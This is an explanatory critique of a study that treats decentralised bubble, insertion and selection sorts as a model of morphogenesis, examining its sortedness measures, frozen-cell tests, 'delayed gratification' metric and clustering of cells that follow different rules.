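# Self-sorting arrays: what Zhang, Goldstein and Levin found in simple sorting algorithms, and what it shows about goals in machines

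## What is a self-sorting array, and why did the authors build one?

A self-sorting array is a list of numbers in which each number moves itself by running its own small rule. The rule compares the number with some of the others and, depending on the result, makes it trade places with another. Computers usually sort a list with a single procedure that moves all the numbers, but a self-sorting array has no such central procedure. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, built these arrays to ask whether anything like problem-solving can appear in a system so simple that no mechanism could be hidden in it. They posted the paper as a preprint in December 2023, and *Adaptive Behavior* published it in August 2024.

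Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, is prominent in diverse intelligence, a research field that looks for problem-solving in cells, tissues, machines and other systems, with or without brains. When a living tissue does something clever, a sceptic can always suppose that some undiscovered part is responsible, because even a single molecular pathway is so detailed. Sorting algorithms leave much less room for that objection, since they are a few lines long and students have studied them closely for decades. Levin and his co-authors, Taining Zhang of Harvard's Wyss Institute and Adam Goldstein of Oxford, reasoned that if such code did something nobody had written into it, a hidden component could not be the explanation.

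To decide what would count as problem-solving, they turned to the psychologist William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890). James contrasted two magnets with Romeo and Juliet. Magnets separated by a piece of wood press against it forever, because going around it would mean first moving apart, while Romeo and Juliet find another route to each other. Intelligence in James's sense is this ability to reach the same end by different means, and it comes in degrees. Because this definition requires an end, they also needed a definition of "goal", and they took a minimal one from 1940s cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A goal in this sense is a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite disturbances, whether or not the system knows what it is aiming at.

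A sorted list meets that definition, which is unsurprising because the authors chose the rules to produce one. The findings that drew attention were about behaviour they did not program, which appeared when some cells were damaged or when cells in the same list followed different rules.

### Why sorting stands in for a tadpole's face

The self-sorting array is modelled on morphogenesis, the process by which a body takes shape. In experiments that Levin helped to run, tadpoles with scrambled facial features still grew into frogs with largely normal faces, as the misplaced parts moved until they reached the right positions. A fixed set of movements could not do this, because the same movements from a different starting point would end somewhere else. Biologists call such development "regulative", and Zhang and colleagues treat it as error correction, in which a tissue moves towards a target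 anatomy and stops when it gets there.

They borrow one feature of it, the arrangement of parts in a fixed order along a single axis, from head to tail. Each number in the list stands for a cell or an organ, and its value determines where along the axis it belongs, so sorting the list corresponds to unscrambling the face.

This is a severe simplification. The model reduces a face to a line of cells that only swap places, while real cells also divide, die and change type. It also assumes that any two cells can compare their numbers and determine unambiguously which belongs further left, whereas a tissue has to establish this chemically. The authors deliberately kept little of the biology, and they are open about this. The arrays therefore bear more directly on what simple rules can do than on how tadpoles rearrange their faces.

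### The three rules

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin started from three textbook sorting methods. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order, so each pass moves the largest remaining number to the end. Insertion sort builds a sorted section from the left, taking each number in turn and moving it left into its place. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the unsorted part and swaps it with the first number in that part.

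In each case they then had the numbers, which they call cells, make the decisions. The differences are easiest to see in a short list such as 3 4 1 2.

A bubble cell can read its two neighbours. It moves left if it is smaller than the cell on its left, and right if it is larger than the cell on its right. Only the 4 and the 1 are neighbours in the wrong order here, so they swap, giving 3 1 4 2. Now there are two such pairs, 3 with 1 and 4 with 2. After both pairs swap, the list is 1 3 2 4, and a fourth swap, between 3 and 2, finishes the sort.

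An insertion cell can read every cell to its left but can swap only with the nearest of them, and only when everything to its left is already in order. The 1 finds 3 4 on its left, in order, and steps past both: 3 1 4 2, then 1 3 4 2. Until then the rule holds the 2 still, because the cells to its left are out of order. Then it passes the 4 and the 3. Four swaps again. (One figure legend in the preprint makes the cell wait for the cells on its *right* to be sorted. This is almost certainly a slip, since another legend describes an ordered left side that one cell joins at a time.)

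A selection cell instead stores a target position, which starts at the far left for every cell. If the cell is smaller than the one in that position, the two swap, however far apart they are. If it is larger, the swap fails and its target shifts one place to the right. In 3 4 1 2, if the 1 goes first, it swaps with the 3, giving 1 4 3 2. The 2 then targets the first position, but the 1 there is smaller, so the 2 shifts its target to the second position and swaps with the 4, which sorts the list in two swaps.

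Zhang and colleagues present all three as local rules, but only the bubble rule is strictly local. The insertion and selection rules also work without a central program moving the numbers, but they use more than local information. An insertion cell at the right-hand end of a list of 100 has to check whether the other 99 cells are in order. A selection cell has a memory and can jump the whole length of the list in one move, which in a tadpole would be like a piece of the snout swapping places with a piece of the tail.

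### Counting order, and counting swaps

The paper's main measure of progress is sortedness, the share of cells that are larger than the cell on their left, with the first cell always counted. For a list of $N$ cells with values $V_1, \dots, V_N$,

$$S = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i \ge 2 : V_i > V_{i-1} \,\}}{N}.$$

A fully sorted list scores 100%. A random list of 100 different numbers scores about 50%, because each cell after the first has an even chance of being larger than its left neighbour.

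An older way to measure disorder is to count inversions, which are pairs of numbers, adjacent or not, that stand in the wrong order. A sorted list has none. The two measures can disagree. In 3 4 1 2, three of the four cells count as sorted, so $S$ is 75%, yet four of the six pairs are inversions. (The example is not in the paper.) The first bubble swap produces 3 1 4 2, which has only three inversions, but sortedness drops to 50%, even though the move was correct and no cells are damaged. Sortedness depends only on how neighbours compare, so it can miss progress between numbers further apart.

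For the efficiency tests, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin ran each rule 100 times on lists of 100 cells in random order. All three rules sorted their lists completely. The researchers counted work first as swaps alone and then as swaps plus comparisons, reasoning that a living cell uses energy to sense as well as to move.

| Cell-view rule | Average swaps | Swaps, against the ordinary version | Swaps plus comparisons, against the ordinary version |
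|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 2,448.8 | no significant difference | 1.5 times fewer |
| Insertion | 2,482.8 | no significant difference | 2.03 times fewer |
| Selection | 1,095.5 | about 11 times as many | about 1.17 times as many |

Arithmetic guarantees that the swap counts for bubble and insertion agree, so the agreement is not really an experimental finding. Call any pair of numbers in the wrong order an inversion. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order removes exactly one inversion, because every other number stays on the same side of both. Both rules make only swaps of this kind, and so do the ordinary versions, so on any given list all four need exactly as many swaps as the list has inversions at the start. A list of 100 has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and in a random list each pair is equally likely to be in either order, so the average number of inversions is half that,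 2,475. The averages in the table fall on either side of this figure. The standard deviation for a random list is about 168, so an average over 100 runs should typically land within about 17 of 2,475, and the larger of the two misses here, 26, is not unusual.

The same argument proves that the bubble rule works. The number of inversions falls with every swap and cannot fall below zero, so the swapping has to stop. It stops only when no two neighbours are in the wrong order, which means the list is sorted.

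Selection cells need fewer than half as many swaps as cells following the other two rules, because they swap over long distances and one long swap can remove many inversions. Ordinary selection sort needs far fewer still, at most 99 for 100 numbers, because it finds the smallest remaining number before each swap. Selection cells don't search first. They all start with the front position as their target, so a cell can take that position and then be displaced by a smaller one.

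The comparison counts are harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cell-view versions save effort because cells stop comparing once they reach their target position. But a bubble cell has no target position, so it can only determine whether to move by comparing.

A rough calculation from textbook step counts, again not in the paper, makes the advantage look more doubtful. Ordinary bubble sort on 100 numbers needs up to 4,950 comparisons and about 2,475 swaps, or roughly 7,300 steps in all. Dividing by 1.5 gives about 4,900 steps for the cell-view version, or about two per swap, which is enough for one comparison and the swap itself. That leaves almost no steps for comparisons after which a cell stays put, though a hundred cells repeatedly checking their neighbours should make many of these. The insertion figure is odder. Ordinary insertion sort takes about 5,050 steps, and dividing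 by 2.03 gives about 2,490, which is barely more than the number of swaps, even though the rule has each cell check everything to its left. The authors may have counted steps in the ordinary versions differently, but on these numbers the gain could easily come from not counting comparisons that led to no move.

### An older relative

Letting numbers sort themselves in parallel by swapping with their neighbours was not new. The reference page *Odd-even transposition sort* cites a 1973 work by Donald Knuth for such a method. The lecture notes *Distributed Sorting* (2018) describe its two alternating phases. In one phase, the cells at odd positions compare themselves with their left neighbours, and in the other, with their right neighbours. Any pair in the wrong order swaps. All the comparisons within a phase can happen at once, because no cell belongs to two pairs, and $n$ phases are always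 enough to sort $n$ numbers. The method works because, as *Odd Even Sorting Network* explains, each swap of two neighbours in the wrong order removes an inversion. The bubble rule works for the same reason.

So a hundred numbers need at most a hundred rounds. This time saving is the usual reason for sorting in parallel, but a count of total steps does not measure it.

Programmers have also long given each number its own process. *Odd Even Transposition Parallel*, from the code library The Algorithms, does this, with each process exchanging messages only with its neighbours. OrHai and Teuscher (2011), in *Spatial Sorting Algorithms for Parallel Computing in Networks*, presented sorting algorithms for computer networks in which distant parts may not be able to communicate efficiently. Odd-even transposition sort is so similar to a self-sorting array that a notebook recreating Levin's idea,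 *Context Completes the Rule* (2025), uses it as the "decentralized" version, without naming it. Zhang and colleagues' contribution was to treat such a list like an animal in a behavioural experiment, obstructing it, mixing it with others and watching what it did.

### Is the system deterministic?

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithms deterministic and stress that "there was no stochasticity in the algorithms". This is true of the three rules, since none of them uses a random number. But they gave each cell its own thread, a strand of a program that the computer runs alongside others, plus a main thread to start the cells and monitor them. Unless the programmer imposes an order, the computer's scheduler determines which thread runs next, and the order can differ between runs. *Discussion of a Parallel Bubble Sort*, a university teaching page, describes a similar program in which each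 thread locks a pair of numbers, compares them and perhaps swaps them "from time to time", in no fixed sequence.

The paper's methods describe no locks and no order of turns. One legend states that every cell has a chance to move at each time step, but this does not specify how conflicting moves are resolved. In the list 3 2 1, the 2 is smaller than its left neighbour and larger than its right neighbour, so the bubble rule as written would move it both left and right, and something has to determine which move happens. Odd-even transposition sort avoids this conflict by alternating between phases, but the three cell-view rules contain nothing equivalent.

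How much this matters depends on the rule. It should not matter for insertion cells, provided each cell reads an up-to-date list. Only the leftmost cell that is smaller than its left neighbour can move, so the scheduler has no choice to make. For bubble cells, the final order and the number of swaps are fixed, but the sequence of swaps can vary. From 3 1 4 2, the next list could be 1 3 4 2 or 3 1 2 4, and in longer lists the rises and dips in sortedness can come at different points.

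With selection cells, even the number of swaps can depend on which cell moves first. The list 3 4 1 2 took two swaps when the 1 moved first. If the 2 moves first, it swaps with the 3 to take the front position, and then the 1 swaps with the 2. The list passes through 2 4 1 3, 1 4 2 3 and 1 2 4 3 before it is sorted, for a total of four swaps.

The scheduler's choices would not affect the efficiency results much, because averaging over 100 runs smooths them out along with the random starting orders. They matter more for the authors' account of what happens when a list runs into damaged cells. The authors cite the absence of randomness as a reason to take the arrays' backward steps seriously, but the timing of the threads may introduce some randomness for bubble and selection cells.

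## Do the arrays really work around obstacles?

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin created obstacles by freezing some of the cells in a list. A frozen cell keeps its number but never starts a move. Other cells can still swap places with a movable frozen cell, but any swap involving an immovable one fails. The researchers ran the sorting algorithms on lists with one, two or three frozen cells and counted the errors left at the end. An error is a cell with a smaller number than the cell on its left. A random list of 100 cells starts with about 50 errors. Each average below comes from 100 runs.

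| Rule and type of frozen cell | 1 frozen | 2 frozen | 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

For all three rules, the cell-view version left fewer errors than the ordinary one. It is hard to know how much this comparison shows, because in an ordinary sort a central procedure starts every move. It isn't obvious what it means for one number in such a sort to lack initiative, and the paper's methods do not define it.

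### Damage that other cells can repair

The zero in the first row follows from the bubble rule. When two neighbours are in the wrong order, the larger can move right and the smaller can move left, so one working cell is enough to fix the pair. With a single movable frozen cell, every such pair contains a working cell, so the list must end up fully sorted.

By the same reasoning, an error can survive only between two adjacent frozen cells. Two frozen cells can therefore leave at most one error, and three at most two. The reported average for three is 2.64, which the published rule cannot produce if the cells keep going until none can move. Either the program differs from the rule in the paper or some runs stopped early. The 13.24 for selection cells also does not fit the two figures before it, and the authors do not comment on it.

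Insertion cells raise a bigger problem, because they can't move until everything to their left is in order. One frozen cell in the wrong place should therefore permanently stop every cell to its right, leaving more than twenty errors on average in a list of 100. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that insertion cells did better than selection cells when the frozen cells were movable, and better than bubble cells when they were immovable. Their program must handle frozen cells differently, perhaps by leaving them out of the check. That would be a special provision for damage, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not write.

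### A cell that nothing can pass

Bubble cells only swap with neighbours, so none can get past an immovable cell. The cells on each side sort separately. The order then tends to break at both borders of the immovable cell, because the largest number on its left is probably larger than its own number, and the smallest on its right is probably smaller. The expected number of errors is therefore slightly under two per immovable cell.

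The prediction can be exact. Suppose the fixed cell is in position $p$ of a list of $n$. The left border is in order only if the fixed cell is the largest of the first $p$ numbers, which has a chance of $1/p$, and the right border works the same way. Averaged over all positions, the expected number of errors is

$$E = 2 - \frac{2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

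For 100 cells this is 1.90. Extending the calculation, which is not in the paper, gives 3.67 for two fixed cells and 5.35 for three. The reported averages are 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. The bubble arrays ended up almost exactly as disordered as they would have been if no cell ever got around a fixed one.

The low error counts also make the result look better than it is. With a fixed cell in the middle of a list of 100, the finished list typically has two errors and a sortedness of 98%. Each side is in order, but about half of its numbers belong on the other side, and about half of the original inversions remain.

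By the paper's own numbers, bubble cells don't get around an immovable cell. They stop at the barrier, like the magnets in William James's comparison. Levin's descriptions leave this out. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, he told Solms, a neuropsychologist, that when the algorithms meet a barrier they back off, and "eventually they go around and things improve." In another episode, *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, he said that a list with broken cells will "unsort the string a little bit" to get around the defect.

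Selection cells do get around a fixed cell. One fixed cell in the wrong place makes at least one error unavoidable, and selection cells left an average of 1.0, so the other 99 had sorted themselves around it about as well as possible. They did this with long-distance swaps, the least lifelike part of the model, which let them jump over the fixed cell.

### An earlier test of faulty sorting

A decade earlier, the computer scientist David Ackley had shown in *Beyond efficiency* (2013) that inefficient sorting can be robust. He sorted shuffled decks of 52 cards with a component that gave a random answer to 10% of comparisons. He measured the error in each result by adding up how far every card was from its proper place, up to a maximum of 1,352. Over 1,000 decks, ordinary bubble sort ended far closer to the right order than quicksort and merge sort, two much faster methods. The Hackage page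 for *Tensort*, a later software project that builds on his test, gives the errors as 202 for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort.

Ackley's explanation was that bubble sort compares the same cards again and again, so it repairs many of its mistakes, and moves cards only one place at a time, so a mistake does little damage. When he repeated each comparison six times in the faster methods and took the most common answer, they became competitive. They fell behind again when he made the faulty component repeat its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error then rose to nearly 90, while the errors of both modified methods exceeded 250.

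He studied a different kind of fault, in which the cards always moved when they were supposed to and only the comparisons went wrong. Short moves helped with faulty comparisons, but they trap bubble cells behind a cell that can't move. A feature that protects a sorting method from one fault can expose it to another.

### Backing up to get ahead

The final errors show only where a list ends up. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim about the route: that arrays give up some order in order to gain more later. They call this delayed gratification and measure it as

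$$D = \frac{\text{rise} - \text{fall}}{\text{fall}},$$

where the fall is an unbroken drop in sortedness and the rise is the unbroken climb after it. If the climb only wins back what the list lost, $D$ is 0. If the climb is twice the drop, $D$ is 1. (One figure legend instead gives the plain ratio of rise to fall, which is always larger by 1. The reported averages fit the first formula, because a ratio of 0.24 would mean that the lists mostly failed to recover.)

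The paper's example is a short list with a frozen cell in the third position. The cell with value 3 belongs there but cannot get in, so it moves to the fourth position. Sortedness drops, then rises after the 5 and the 6 swap. Only selection cells have target positions, so the example appears to show the selection rule.

In the experiments, the average $D$ for bubble cells was 0.24 with no frozen cells, and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion cells it was 1.10, 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19. Selection cells, the ones that can get past a barrier, showed no clear trend.

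The ordinary algorithms show the effect too, and in bubble and insertion sort it grows with the number of frozen cells. The ordinary selection sort scored 2.77 higher than its cell-view version. If $D$ measured something like patience, the ordinary selection sort, a textbook procedure with a central controller, would have the most.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection that something wandering at random also moves away from its goal at times and later gets closer. Backing up therefore counts as problem-solving only if it happens specifically because of barriers. They argue that the bubble and insertion results pass this test because $D$ rises as they add frozen cells. But with no frozen cells, the average $D$ is already about two-thirds of its highest value for bubble cells and more than nine-tenths for insertion cells.

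### The list 2, 4, 1, 3

A list of four numbers shows where these dips come from. In 2 4 1 3, with no frozen cells, sortedness is 75%. Only the 4 and the 1 are neighbours in the wrong order, so swapping them is the only possible move for either bubble or insertion cells. That swap gives 2 1 4 3, and sortedness falls to 50%. Two more swaps take it to 100%. The fall was 25 points and the rise 50, so $D$ is 1. There was no obstacle to work around and no alternative to the swap that lowered sortedness, even though the result looks like delayed gratification.

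Measured by inversions, the same three swaps make steady progress, from three to two, one and none. Every swap that bubble and insertion cells make removes an inversion, so by this measure they never move away from the goal, even when frozen cells prevent some swaps. Programmers already use this property. Computer Things' *When would you ever want bubblesort?* (2023) recommends bubble sort for video games that have little time to sort before each frame, because every swap leaves the list more ordered.

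Sortedness can fall because a swap also gives each of the two numbers a new neighbour on its other side. It falls when the numbers on both sides of the pair lie between the two in value, as 2 and 3 lie between 1 and 4. In a random list, this is true of one in six out-of-order pairs that have a neighbour on each side, so dips should be common from the start.

A defender of the paper could reply that progress will always look steady by some measure. If we count the steps he still has to walk, Romeo keeps getting closer to Juliet even while he goes around the wall. That is a fair point, so a steadily falling number cannot by itself rule out problem-solving. But Romeo turns aside only because there is a wall, whereas the array's sortedness dips even when nothing is in its way.

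The remaining evidence is that $D$ rises as frozen cells are added, but $D$ is a poor guide to what changed. Zhang and colleagues take a higher value to mean more backtracking, but $D$ measures net gain relative to the fall before it. A list that loses 10 points and regains 12 has a $D$ of 0.2, while one that loses 2 and regains 4 has a $D$ of 1, though it backtracked much less. The increase could therefore come from smaller dips or from longer climbs. Thread timing can also affect $D$ for bubble cells. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether dips cluster near the frozen cells, as they should if the cells were working around them. The trend may well be real, but it is small and nobody has explained it. There is much better evidence that cell-view sorting tolerates some kinds of damage.

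### Do the cells have "no feedback"?

Zhang and colleagues find the arrays' behaviour more striking because the algorithms were, in their words, "purely open-loop with no feedback". An open-loop system acts without checking the result, like a toaster on a timer. Levin made the same point to Solms, saying that the code never checks how the sorting is going or whether the list is sorted.

No cell monitors the whole list, but each compares values before it moves, and its next comparison uses the list as the last swap left it. If a swap fails, the pair is still in the wrong order and the cell can try again. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, an independent web visualisation of the experiments, describes the bubble cell's loop as looking at both neighbours, comparing values, and swapping if the order is wrong. A thermostat similarly keeps no record of whether the heating came on,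 but it reads the temperature again.

An open-loop sorter would carry out a fixed series of swaps whatever the numbers were. It could sort 3 4 1 2 by swapping the second and third positions, then the first and second, then the third and fourth, then the second and third again. But the same four swaps would turn the sorted list 1 2 3 4 into 3 4 1 2, whereas bubble cells would leave it alone.

The other two rules use even more feedback. An insertion cell checks whether everything to its left is in order, which is nearly a check that the whole list is sorted. A selection cell's next move depends on whether its last one worked. In the paper's example, the 3 fails to enter the third position and tries the fourth. Without feedback, the arrays would be a poor model of error correction in a growing body. Bubble cells can repair the order around a movable frozen cell because they compare again after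 every move, so the repair requires no hidden ability.

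## Why do cells that follow the same rule gather together?

Because every cell carries its own rule, one list can hold cells that follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues call this a chimeric array, after chimeras, animals whose bodies contain cells from more than one lineage. They assigned each cell a rule at random, choosing from either two rules or all three, and let the cells sort until the list's sortedness stopped changing. They call the rule a cell follows its "algotype", Goldstein's word for a behavioural type. No cell could read its own algotype or any other cell's, because none of the three rules refers to algotypes.

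Every mixture still sorted its list completely. This is easy to prove for mixtures of bubble and insertion cells. If any neighbours are in the wrong order, consider the leftmost such pair. If it includes a bubble cell, that cell will swap with its neighbour. If both are insertion cells, the smaller one can move left, because all the cells to its left are in order. So the list can't stop until it is sorted.

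Arrays that mixed two rules took a number of swaps between the averages for each rule alone. Bubble and insertion cells together took 2,476 swaps on average, which again is the expected number of inversions. Bubble and selection cells took 1,741, close to the midpoint of their separate averages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that efficiencies "combine linearly", but selection and insertion cells took 1,535 swaps, about 14% below their midpoint.

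Surprisingly, partway through a sort, cells with the same algotype were next to each other more often than they would be by chance.

### Half at the start, half at the end

The aggregation value measures this grouping. It is the share of cells whose left-hand neighbour has the same algotype:

$$A = \frac{\#\{\, i \ge 2 : T_i = T_{i-1} \,\}}{N},$$

where $T_i$ is the algotype of the cell in position $i$. With two equally common types in random order, each neighbour has about an even chance of matching, so $A$ starts near 0.5.

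Aggregation must also end at about the level expected by chance. Once the list is sorted, each cell's position depends only on its number, and the researchers assigned the algotypes without regard to the numbers. The algotypes, read from the smallest number to the largest, therefore form another random sequence. If all the numbers are different, a list's final aggregation value is fixed before any cell moves, so any grouping beyond that level has to be temporary.

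As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran lists in which the two types were only labels and all the cells followed the same rule. They report these peaks, from 100 runs of each mixture:

| Mixture | Peak with two rules | Peak in the control | Time of the two-rule peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% of the run |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

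The controls peak well above 0.5, even though a meaningless label can't draw cells together, because a peak is the highest point of a fluctuating curve. In a random list of 100 cells, $A$ has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The highest value among ten independent random lists would average about 0.58, and the highest among fifty about 0.61. A run has many hundreds of swaps, so $A$ has many chances to reach values that high.

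So the right comparison is between the two columns of peaks, where the mixtures exceed their controls by 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12. The controls' standard deviations are 0.04 to 0.05, so over 100 runs even an excess of 0.04 is far too large to be due to chance. The bubble and insertion result is still the least certain, because its peak of 0.65 is no higher than the control for a different mixture, and the paper does not state which rule the cells in each control shared.

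In a figure legend in the preprint, grouping instead peaks at 60% and the controls stay flat at 50%. Both results could be right if the runs were averaged differently. Averaging the highest point of each run gives high peaks even for the controls. Averaging the 100 curves before finding the peak cancels the random variation, which leaves the controls flat and the real effect at about 60%. The paper doesn't confirm that this is what happened, but this would also explain two oddities in a later experiment.

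If it is right, the effect is real but modest. A list of 100 cells falls into groups that average two cells at 0.5, about two and a half at 0.6, and only three and a half at 0.72.

The mixture of all three rules is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that it also started at 0.5 and peaked at 0.62, but cells of three equally common types should match their neighbours only a third of the time. A starting value of 0.5 would require about two-thirds of the cells to follow one rule. If the 0.5 is a mistake and the correct value is 0.33, the rise would be the largest in the paper. Zhang and colleagues give no control for this mixture.

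### Fast cells and slow cells

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cells group together because some rules work faster than others. Cells with a more efficient rule reach their part of the list early and sit next to each other until slower cells arrive and move in between them.

Suppose half of the cells numbered 41 to 50 are fast and half are slow. The fast 42, 44 and 47 may arrive first and end up side by side, but the list isn't sorted until the slow 43 moves between 42 and 44. If all ten cells had the number 5 instead, any order among them would be correct, so the slow cells wouldn't have to move between the fast ones, and the groups could last.

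The researchers ran this version with 100 cells, with each number from 1 to 10 appearing ten times. The grouping lasted in the two mixtures that contained selection cells, with a final aggregation value of 0.65 for bubble and selection cells and 0.70 for insertion and selection cells. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, aggregation peaked early, at 0.63 after 13% of the run. Zhang and colleagues took this as support for the speed explanation, since selection cells need far fewer swaps than bubble or insertion cells, which need about the same number as each other.

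(The oddities are here. They give the bubble and selection mixture a maximum of 0.69 at the very end of the run but a final value of 0.65, and they describe 0.65 as higher than the earlier peak, which was 0.72. Both statements make sense if 0.69 and 0.72 are averages of each run's highest point, and the 0.65 belongs to an averaged curve whose counterpart with different numbers peaked near 0.6.)

The test is weaker than it looks because of how the cells handle ties. In the paper's methods, a bubble or insertion cell swaps only if one number is strictly larger than the other, so two neighbouring 5s never swap. Since these cells move one place at a time, no 5 can get past another. A fast 5 that starts behind a slow 5 is still behind it when the list is sorted.

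In a mixture of bubble and insertion cells, the ten 5s therefore finish in the same order they started in. Their algotypes are still randomly arranged, so $A$ must return to about 0.5. This would happen even if bubble cells were a hundred times faster, so we can't infer anything about speed from the absence of lasting groups in this mixture.

Selection cells can overtake other cells because they jump, which could alone explain why only the mixtures containing them kept their groups. (The paper is inconsistent about whether selection cells can swap with equal numbers. The methods allow a swap only with a larger number, but a figure legend rules one out only when the other number is smaller, which would let two 5s swap.) Speed may well matter too, since a small selection cell can reach the front in one jump and send a bubble cell far to the right, from where it has to move back one place at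 a time. Separating the effects of speed and jumping would require slowing the selection cells down and checking whether the groups still lasted.

### Does the grouping aim for a number?

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the repeated numbers. They write that the grouping can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69, rather than growing as large as possible.

The clustering stays below its possible maximum. In a sorted list with ten cells of each number, it could reach about 0.9 if each set of ten split into one block per algotype and adjacent blocks from neighboring sets had the same algotype. If the faster cells came first in every set, it would be about 0.8. The reported values fall between 0.8 and chance, which is also where an incomplete separation of fast and slow cells would put them.

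An array can stop at a particular aggregation value without having that value as a goal. Under the paper's definition of a goal, the test is whether the array returns to a state after being disturbed. Suppose someone exchanges two 5s in a sorted list, one following bubble sort and the other selection sort. This can change the aggregation value, but the numbers are still in order. No cell has a larger number to its left, so no cell swaps, and the aggregation value stays where the exchange put it. If someone exchanges two different numbers instead, the cells sort them back. By this test, sorted order is a goal of the array, but no particular degree of grouping is.

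### The cells that wait

The bubble and insertion rules need the same total number of swaps, so that number can't explain why cells of each type group together, even briefly. But the rules differ in when cells can move. A bubble cell can start at once, while an insertion cell has to wait until everything to its left is in order. Until then, it behaves just like a movable frozen cell.

This is enough to produce groups. Suppose two insertion cells, 7 and 3, are waiting because something further left is out of order, and a bubble cell, 5, is between them, giving 7 5 3. The 5 is smaller than its left neighbour and larger than its right one, so it swaps with one of them. The result is either 5 7 3 or 7 3 5, and in both the insertion cells are next to each other. Any other bubble cell that moves between them has to leave too. If the insertion cells were in the right order, as in 3 5 7, the bubble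 cell could stay.

So the waiting cells that are in the wrong order end up side by side, and bubble cells collect in the gaps that remain. Later, as order spreads from the left, the insertion cells start to move and the groups dissolve. An early peak is what this account predicts, and the reported one came about a fifth of the way through. (The account is worked out from the published rules and is not in the paper. Recording which pairs of insertion cells become neighbours, and when, would test it.)

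A cell's type affects which cells end up beside it, because it determines when and how far the cell moves. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that nobody could have predicted the grouping in advance because no rule refers to a cell's type. But different strategies don't always produce grouping. With repeated numbers, bubble and insertion cells finish with no more grouping than chance would produce, contrary to vladiim's argument in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, that agents with different local strategies will of course segregate. The outcome depends on details such as waiting, jumping and ties.

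### Cells that want opposite orders

In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues had the two kinds of cell sort in opposite directions. The lists started at about 50% sortedness, measured as increasing order, and none became fully sorted:

| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | Final sortedness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.73% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.31% |

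A figure above 50% means that the cells sorting upwards prevailed. Bubble cells prevailed over both other kinds, and selection cells over insertion cells. The contest between bubble and selection cells was the closest, and the only one in which sortedness clearly changed direction. It dropped sharply, climbed back to around 48% and then fell again.

The waiting rule explains why insertion cells lose. An insertion cell that sorts downwards presumably moves only once everything to its left is in decreasing order, but the bubble cells keep putting those cells in increasing order. Most insertion cells should therefore wait forever.

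A simple calculation can check this. Suppose that 50 insertion cells never start a move. They can't pass each other, so they keep their original order. Bubble cells can't stay between two insertion cells that are in the wrong order, so every such pair ends up side by side and leaves one error, while all the other neighbours end up correct. Fifty cells in random order make 49 consecutive pairs, and on average half of them, 24.5, are in the wrong order. The expected final sortedness is 75.5%, and the reported figure is 73.73%. The insertion cells did little more than obstruct the sorting. The few near the front that could sometimes start a move may account for the remaining difference.

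The groups did not dissolve in these runs. Zhang and colleagues report that every final aggregation value was above the starting value of about 0.5, as one would expect if the waiting never ends.

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin describe the outcome both as a stable point after which nothing changes and as a balance in which individual cells can still move. The second description is right for bubble and insertion cells, at least at the front of the list. If a bubble cell with value 2 is in first place and an insertion cell with value 5 is in second, the 5 moves left because its rule puts larger numbers first, and then the 2 moves back. The two can keep swapping indefinitely because nothing in the rules stops them.

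### From lists to flatworms

Zhang and colleagues use the grouping to make a prediction about flatworms. A flatworm can rebuild its head from stem cells, and the shape of the head differs between species. If one worm contained stem cells from two species, it is unclear whether it would build one species' head, build an intermediate shape, or never stop remodelling. The researchers predict, based on the arrays, a patchwork of small islands of tissue, each with the identity of one species.

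The arrays support this only loosely. When both kinds of cell sort in the same direction and all the numbers differ, the groups disappear by the end. Arrays whose two kinds of cell sort in opposite directions are a better comparison, since the two species would be building different heads, and in those arrays the groups do last. But with bubble and insertion cells, the groups last because one kind can't move until other cells reach a certain order, which they never do. Flatworm stem cells may have no equivalent of that. The groups also form along a single line, while an island of tissue has to hold together in three dimensions.

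Finding islands would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because cells of different species may carry different adhesion molecules, and those alone could sort the cells into patches. The distinctive part of the prediction is that islands should form even without such differences, so a test would have to remove the differences or use species that lack them. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*, a list that runs into 2026, includes simulations and experiments on flatworm regeneration, but none of its titles since the sorting paper mentions worms with mixed stem cells. Another laboratory may have tried the experiment.

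### Has anyone else measured it?

Several people have rebuilt parts of the sorting experiments, but their versions do not measure the grouping. The notebook *Context Completes the Rule* mixes cells that sort upwards, sort backwards, swap at random or do nothing. Its code attaches each rule to a position in the list instead of to a number, so a number that moves then follows the rule at its new position. The pattern of rules never changes, so the aggregation value could not change either.

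The web visualisation *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* has a "Chimeric Clustering" mode in which all the cells follow the bubble rule, but some sort upwards and others downwards. The mode reports no figures. *Truth Bubbles* (2025), a notebook whose listed author is "Generated Analysis", applies the paper's methods to radix sort, which sorts numbers digit by digit. It measures sortedness and delayed gratification in lists of 16 numbers.

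A proper replication would take little work, because it needs only the three rules, a fixed order of turns and a record of each cell's type. It should report the averaged curves and the average of the runs' highest points separately, for both the mixtures and the controls.

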